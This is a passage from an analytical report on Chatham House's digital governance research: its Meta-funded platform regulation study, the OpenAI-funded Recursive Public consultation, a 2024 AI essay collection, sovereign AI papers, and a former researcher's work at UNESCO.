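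At that point the team had only three groups. Digital Watch's *Do diverging platform regulations risk an open internet?* (2022) lists them as independent regulation, proactive monitoring and "firm regimes". The team later added groups for user rights and data localisation, while the number of laws stayed the same. This is a good reason to take seriously the team's warning that the groups are illustrative.

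In the Internet Governance Forum transcript, Owen Bennett of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, doubted that countries could harmonise their laws, or even that they always should, because each was responding to its own problems. But he thought regulators with different laws could still agree on how to do a risk assessment or a transparency report. Usama Khilji, speaking about Pakistan, warned that governments in places with weaker rule of law had pointed to the German law to justify their own. This is a serious problem for any plan to spread good regulation by example, because a government can copy a law's duties without the courts that keep them in check.

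One audience member criticised the team for neglecting the history of "safe harbour" laws, which protect a platform until it knows that particular content is unlawful. The final paper discusses Section 230 in its chapter on the United States, but the dataset excludes laws that only grant immunity.

### Human rights as a common framework

The paper proposes international human rights law as a basis for agreement because most states are already bound by it. Governments could start from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, without first negotiating new principles. Under Article 19, any restriction a state places on expression must be set out clearly in law, serve an aim that the treaty recognises, such as public health, national security or the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

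Tanzania's rules, for example, forbid ridiculing the country or its flag. To pass the test, the government would have to show that users can tell in advance what counts as ridicule, that the ban protects an interest such as public order, and that no milder measure would be enough. The ban would probably fail the first requirement and almost certainly the last.

The paper has three conclusions for platforms, based on the test. Laws and company policies should define which content they restrict, why and how. Platforms should have options between deleting a post and leaving it alone, such as labelling it or showing it to fewer people. Users need a way to challenge mistakes.

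The paper acknowledges that human rights law mainly binds states, while private companies run the platforms. It argues that states can pass the responsibility on by requiring companies to look for human rights risks and correct them, as the European Commission proposed in 2022. It also argues that privacy and health matter online as well as free expression, and that the Article 19 test can help weigh one right against another. It does not claim that human rights can replace criminal law or technical standards.

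A bigger difficulty, according to the paper's chapters on the major powers, is that of the EU, China, Britain and the United States, only the EU puts human rights at the centre of its approach. The paper describes China's system as incompatible with human rights frameworks, British policy as driven by online harm and criminal law, and the American debate as one about the Constitution and civil rights. Human rights law could still be a good test for countries that want to apply it, but the paper gives little reason to expect it to bring these four together.

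The paper's recommendations are more modest than its title suggests. It proposes that regulators develop a shared vocabulary and exchange expertise through networks, which is close to what Bennett had suggested. It also recommends that governments test their laws against human rights treaties, regulate platforms' systems rather than individual posts, protect the neutrality of the bodies that set internet standards, and pay jointly for software that several countries need.

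The paper recommends sending people from industry to work in standards bodies, which is awkward because it also warns that corporate monopolies may undermine these bodies. It specifies that the people should come from businesses that share the government's values, but doesn't explain how to choose those businesses.

### Meta's interest in the result

Apart from the general question of company funding, Meta had a particular interest in this subject because it operates in most countries and saves money when their rules are similar. The paper lists lower compliance costs as a benefit of coordination.

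Meta had also published its own requests to governments in *Charting a Way Forward on Online Content Regulation* (Bickert, 2020). Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice-president for content policy, asked governments to focus on companies' systems and procedures, comply with Article 19 and make their rules work together across borders. All three requests have close counterparts in the 2024 recommendations. Meta's *Corporate Human Rights Policy* likewise commits the company to the UN's principles on business and human rights.

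The similarity does not show that Meta influenced the findings. Global Partners Digital works on human rights anyway, and the paper, by its own account, builds on a 2018 report by David Kaye, the UN's expert on free expression. The paper also makes some points that are unwelcome to a company like Meta. It warns that the biggest platforms may define good practice in ways that smaller rivals cannot afford, and it calls for governments to fund technology outside the American investment model.

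The paper had reasonable safeguards: published questions, outside experts, anonymous reviewers and an acknowledgement of Meta's support. But the acknowledgement does not give the amount or explain whether Meta had any say over the questions or drafts. The appendix also mentions "an industry representative" at the Addis Ababa session without naming the company. The representative was Meg Chang, who led Meta's content regulation policy team for the Asia-Pacific region. She cited the 2020 white paper and argued for global standards. The paper should have disclosed that the only company speaker on the panel worked for its sponsor.

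### AI, and the forecasts by 2026

The paper discusses AI only briefly, almost entirely as a tool for moderation. The chapter on China describes platforms using AI and human workers to remove anything that might attract the government's attention. Elsewhere, the paper argues that automated systems struggle to identify legal but harmful content, so a company afraid of penalties will delete too much. Better models may identify such content more accurately, but they can't settle what a vague law means. None of the 29 questions asks about automated moderation or AI-generated content, although the paper came out more than a year after ChatGPT.

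The authors expected like-minded countries to converge somewhat, but predicted further fragmentation unless governments found new ways to cooperate. Relations between Europe and the United States have mostly fit the prediction of fragmentation. In January 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Meta's chief executive planned to work with Donald Trump against foreign "censorship" and accused Europe of writing it into law. The EU rejected the charge, as Global Governance Programme's *Digital double standards* recounts. A year earlier, Meta had supported a study of common global rules.

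On child safety, by contrast, many countries are moving in a similar direction, though not to the same rules. Digital Watch's *The global struggle to regulate children’s social media use* describes governments across the world replacing voluntary codes with legal requirements, in some cases proposing minimum ages or outright bans. The dataset can hardly measure this change because none of its 29 questions covers users' ages, which makes the authors' limited expertise in children's rights a more important gap than it seemed in 2022.

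The authors thought a single national approach "extremely unlikely" in the United States in the near future, and much of the pressure on platforms there has since come through the courts. According to the March 2026 newsletter in Digital Watch's *All Updates*, two jury verdicts held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to minors and shifted attention from content to platform design. The newsletter also covers a deadlock at the World Trade Organization, where members let their moratorium on electronic commerce lapse. The authors had hoped governments would use the organization, among other forums, to discuss digital trade.

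## What the later Digital Society Programme kept and changed

Two of Buchser's co-authors on the platform study, Alex Krasodomski and Rowan Wilkinson, stayed at Chatham House and wrote or edited much of what the team published next. Their work focused increasingly on whether governments should build digital technology themselves as well as regulate the companies that build it. The platform study had touched on this only briefly, in its recommendation that governments jointly pay for software that several countries need.

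### The new name and the new director

The DSI became the Digital Society Programme between November 2024 and June 2025. Chatham House's *2025-2026 International Strategy Forum Academy Fellowship recruitment guideline topics* (2024), a list of research subjects for prospective fellows, still used the old name. The IGF used the new name in Buchser's biography for its June 2025 meeting.

Krasodomski probably became director at around the same time. He had been research director at Demos, a British think tank, until June 2022, and ran its centre for the study of social media. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays that he edited, describes him as leading the DSI's research on digital public infrastructure, publicly owned AI and relations between states and companies, which is a narrower job than running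 the whole team. In the acknowledgements he thanks Buchser, Rowan Wilkinson and Isabella Wilkinson as members of the DSI. Isabella Wilkinson had moved from the institute's International Security Programme, according to her Chatham House staff biography, *Isabella Wilkinson*. Yasmin Afina left for the UN's disarmament research institute.

The clearest thing today's programme inherited from the DSI is its core team, who were already working together while Buchser was there. Its newer subjects also predate the new name. The November 2024 list already included how countries with limited resources could develop "sovereign AI" and how governments could control the supply of advanced chips.

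### The Recursive Public consultation

The public consultation that OpenAI funded in 2023 was an early attempt by the team to involve more people in decisions about AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. Its seven authors included Krasodomski, who then used a longer surname, and Rowan Wilkinson, but not Buchser. The sign-up form had named a Chatham House AI taskforce, but the report lists the institute itself as a partner, with vTaiwan and a research organisation called the AI Objectives Institute, so the taskforce's contribution is unclear. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

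The organisers recruited 528 people internationally, 327 through a youth network at Chatham House and 212 in Taiwan. Participants used Pol.is, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add new ones. Pol.is groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across opposing groups. The team also used language models to group similar ideas, regardless of who held them.

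The international group first discussed what should top the AI agenda. The young people and the Taiwanese group then discussed a harder question, whether AI should adapt its answers to local culture and law on subjects such as women's rights. The team called the method "recursive" because the results of each discussion were meant to feed into the next.

In the first discussion, 307 of the 389 statements won at least 70 per cent agreement. In the young people's discussion, only two of 51 did. The team concluded that people agree about broad aims but may divide over particular decisions. This is plausible, because many of the early statements were easy to accept. For example, participants agreed by 77 votes to three that the public needs to learn about the benefits and limitations of generative AI. But the two discussions involved different people as well as different questions. Participants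 in Taiwan also discussed the harder question, and 43 of 75 statements there reached 70 per cent agreement, so the question's difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

The young people also agreed more than the count suggests. They voted 207 to 55 (79 per cent, excluding those who passed) against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. They were more evenly split on whether it should reflect local traditions in very religious countries, with 144 in favour and 106 against.

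None of these figures represents world opinion. The participants were volunteers, and in the international group just over half lived in Britain, about half worked in or around AI and roughly 65 per cent were men. The team acknowledged that the pilot also did not end in a decision. vTaiwan's process normally leads to a decision by Taiwan's parliament, but nobody had promised to act on the pilot's results. OpenAI announced a new team to collect public views on how its models should behave, but did not commit itself to any of the pilot's findings.

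### The 2024 essay collection

Also in 2023, Chatham House asked its network of experts for their biggest questions about AI. In June 2024, Krasodomski and colleagues published nine essays meant to answer some of them. Buchser is thanked for her "support and expertise" but is neither an author nor the editor. Google Search funded the collection, and two Google employees, Mira Lane and Stacey King, wrote the closing essay.

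Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute examined proposals for a "CERN for AI". European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, in 1954 to share the cost of equipment that none could afford alone. An AI version would have its own data centres and study safety. It could produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to supply, and offer researchers an alternative to working for those companies.

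The laboratory's biggest problem would be access to the most advanced models, which belong to companies. Physicists go to CERN for its accelerator, but a safety laboratory without the best models would have no such attraction, and it would depend on the companies it studied for information. Jones doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much unless the law backs them. But if a law did compel access, national institutes could use it too, which weakens the case for an international laboratory. He also points out that some risks appear only when people use a system, so a laboratory might miss them. He concludes that such a body could help with some technical research but might be too expensive or unnecessary. His conclusion is more careful than the collection's summary, which presents the laboratory as a way to coordinate global regulation.

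Thomas Schneider defended the Council of Europe's AI treaty, having chaired the committee that negotiated it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. He compares AI to engines. No country has a single "engine law"; governments have separate rules for machines, their operators and their fuel. Traffic rules also vary between countries much more than aviation rules do. The treaty likewise sets common principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each country meet them through its own laws. Ten non-European countries, including the United States and Japan, joined the negotiations before the Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

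Schneider argues that a more flexible treaty will attract more countries. He is probably right, but the same flexibility allows a government to join without changing much. Countries must report regularly on what they have done, which may embarrass a government but can't force it to act. The platform study also proposed existing human rights law as common ground, but this similarity doesn't show that the study influenced the treaty, which the Council of Europe had been exploring since 2019.

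Brandon Jackson proposed a publicly owned "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. He argues that people will not use AI enough to raise productivity until they trust it, and cites a poll in which only 18 per cent of Britons trusted technology companies to develop it responsibly. The early BBC took a share of the price of every radio set sold, so it had to make programmes people wanted. The new corporation would similarly earn most of its income from the use of its products, after an initial £250 million from the state.

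That sum is too small for what Jackson wants. By his own calculation, paying 500 people £100,000 a year for five years would use all of it. He expects the corporation to have preferential access to public computers, but he also wants it to pay museums and other cultural institutions for their data. He wants it to switch off or reprice features that make society less fair, but doing so would reduce its income if those features were popular. The same poll found that only 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly, so public ownership might not bring the trust he hopes for.

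Kathleen Siminyu, who works on language technology for African languages, wanted communities to build AI for their own needs. Her evidence that global models serve these communities badly is dated because it includes a February 2023 test in which an early version of ChatGPT scored zero for translation involving Zulu. Her argument that communities should choose which problems to work on doesn't depend on that test. In 2021, more than 350 volunteers joined an African-led project on leishmaniasis, a neglected disease associated with poverty, and identified several promising drugs for further evaluation.

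The contributors came partly from the DSI's existing network and partly from Krasodomski's. Arthur Gwagwa and Micaela Mantegna, who wrote on colonialism and ethics, belonged to the DSI's Responsible AI Taskforce. Jackson worked for the Public AI Network, which campaigns for public investment in AI, and Krasodomski was a fellow there. The idea of publicly owned AI therefore seems to have reached the team through Krasodomski, though Buchser was still a member at the time. The collection included the idea even though Google provided funding and would face competition from a public corporation. This is better evidence of independence than anything in the 2022 panel or the short video from the institute's project with Google.

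### Public infrastructure and sovereign AI

The renamed programme applied the same interest in public technology to ordinary government services. In *The case for expanding digital public infrastructure*, Wilkinson, Wilkinson and Krasodomski (2025) recommended that governments build shared systems for identity, payments and data transfers. They favoured open-source software that works across departments, because it can save money and make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers. They accepted that such systems may threaten privacy, but thought transparency, democratic oversight and strong legal safeguards could address this.

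Rowan Wilkinson presented the argument at a public panel at Chatham House in January 2026. Wilkinson said that governments could build a system themselves, buy one from a company or rely on existing private services, but that sovereignty over technology could never be absolute, so they should decide where dependence is unacceptable, for example in defence or energy. John Lloyd, of an alliance that promotes open-source public technology, said that the Philippines had cut its costs by 95 per cent compared with its previous commercial system, but gave no breakdown of the figure. David Lawrence of the Centre for British Progress described how the British government had announced a mandatory digital identity scheme and backtracked after a public outcry. The panel had nobody from a civil liberties group to explain the objections. Unlike many of the DSI's early meetings, it also had nobody from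 a large technology company.

In February 2026 the programme turned to AI itself with *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. It advises "middle powers", countries that can't match the United States or China but still want some influence over AI. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Varela Sandoval and colleagues consider complete independence impossible even for the two superpowers, and offer four ways to gain some control.

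| Approach | What a country does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML | It backs the wrong niche or loses the company to a foreign buyer |
| Align | Joins the American or Chinese system in return for access | The United Arab Emirates, a partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | Its partner's priorities change |
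| Share | Pools money and bargaining power with other countries | The EU | Members fail to coordinate |
| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries | Japan | The system is costly to manage, and rival powers grow suspicious |

The scheme is useful because it makes a government decide which kinds of dependence it can accept, but it gives less help with choosing an approach. The Emirates bargained with capital and energy that most countries lack, and a government can't create a company like ASML just by deciding to. The paper also leaves open which forecast of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is most likely. This matters a great deal because a government could negotiate access to foreign models much faster than it could build a specialism like that of Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC, the paper's other example, which has been operating since 1987.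 A country that expects very powerful AI within a few years should probably secure access first and look for a niche afterwards.

The methods are closer to Holland Michel's than to the platform study's. The team read national strategies, interviewed people informally and held workshops, but did not code each strategy against a fixed set of questions. It used the Global AI Index, a ranking of the kind Holland Michel distrusted, to help choose countries. Using such a ranking to find varied examples is less risky than making a high rank a national goal.

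The team has moved a long way from Holland Michel's doubts about the strategic value of the AI race. The 2026 paper takes the race for granted and advises countries on how to live with it, though it rejects the idea that each must either win or lose. Holland Michel's warning about relaxed safety rules applies particularly to a country that has promised to follow a superpower's standards.

Some of the new work resembles earlier work without continuing it. One new publication discusses a jointly governed AI model, patterned on the European aircraft maker Airbus, which recalls Jones's "CERN for AI". Krasodomski worked on both publications, so there may be a connection, but Jones was writing about a laboratory for safety research, while Airbus exists to compete. Others at the institute are also interested in sovereignty. Bego (2026) covers the pursuit of sovereign AI for the International Security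 Programme, in a paper on how spending on military technology could change the AI race.

The history of the commitment to dialogue is better documented. On its current web page, *Digital Society Programme*, the Chatham House team offers to help "policy and technology communities", a phrase the institute also used when it joined the Partnership on AI in 2019. The team still promises a space for candid discussion and lists inclusivity and the role of industry among its research areas.

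### Buchser's work at UNESCO

Buchser continued to work on platform regulation. She works in UNESCO's section for freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, where, according to the IGF, she puts the organisation's platform guidelines into practice with the groups they affect. This includes looking at how advanced AI affects free expression and access to information, which the platform study had largely left out.

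UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023) came out before the platform study, so they did not draw on its published findings. It is unclear whether Buchser helped to write them. An online career profile describes her UNESCO work as "developing guidelines", but IGF mentions only her work on putting them into practice. The guidelines set out duties for governments and companies, and roles for civil society, the media and researchers. UNESCO received more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries during the drafting, according to ERC's *Unesco guidelines for the governance of digital platforms*.

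The main objection to the guidelines was that governments would use them as a "rubber stamp" for laws that restrict speech. Global Partners Digital's *The final text of UNESCO’s Guidelines* (2023) recounts that many companies and campaign groups feared this. Buchser's experience at Chatham House is relevant here because Usama Khilji had raised much the same problem at the DSI's session in Addis Ababa. Global Partners Digital, which also worked on the platform study, considered UNESCO's final text more balanced than the earlier drafts. But a government can still quote the guidelines selectively, so a lot depends on putting them into practice, which is now part of Buchser's job.
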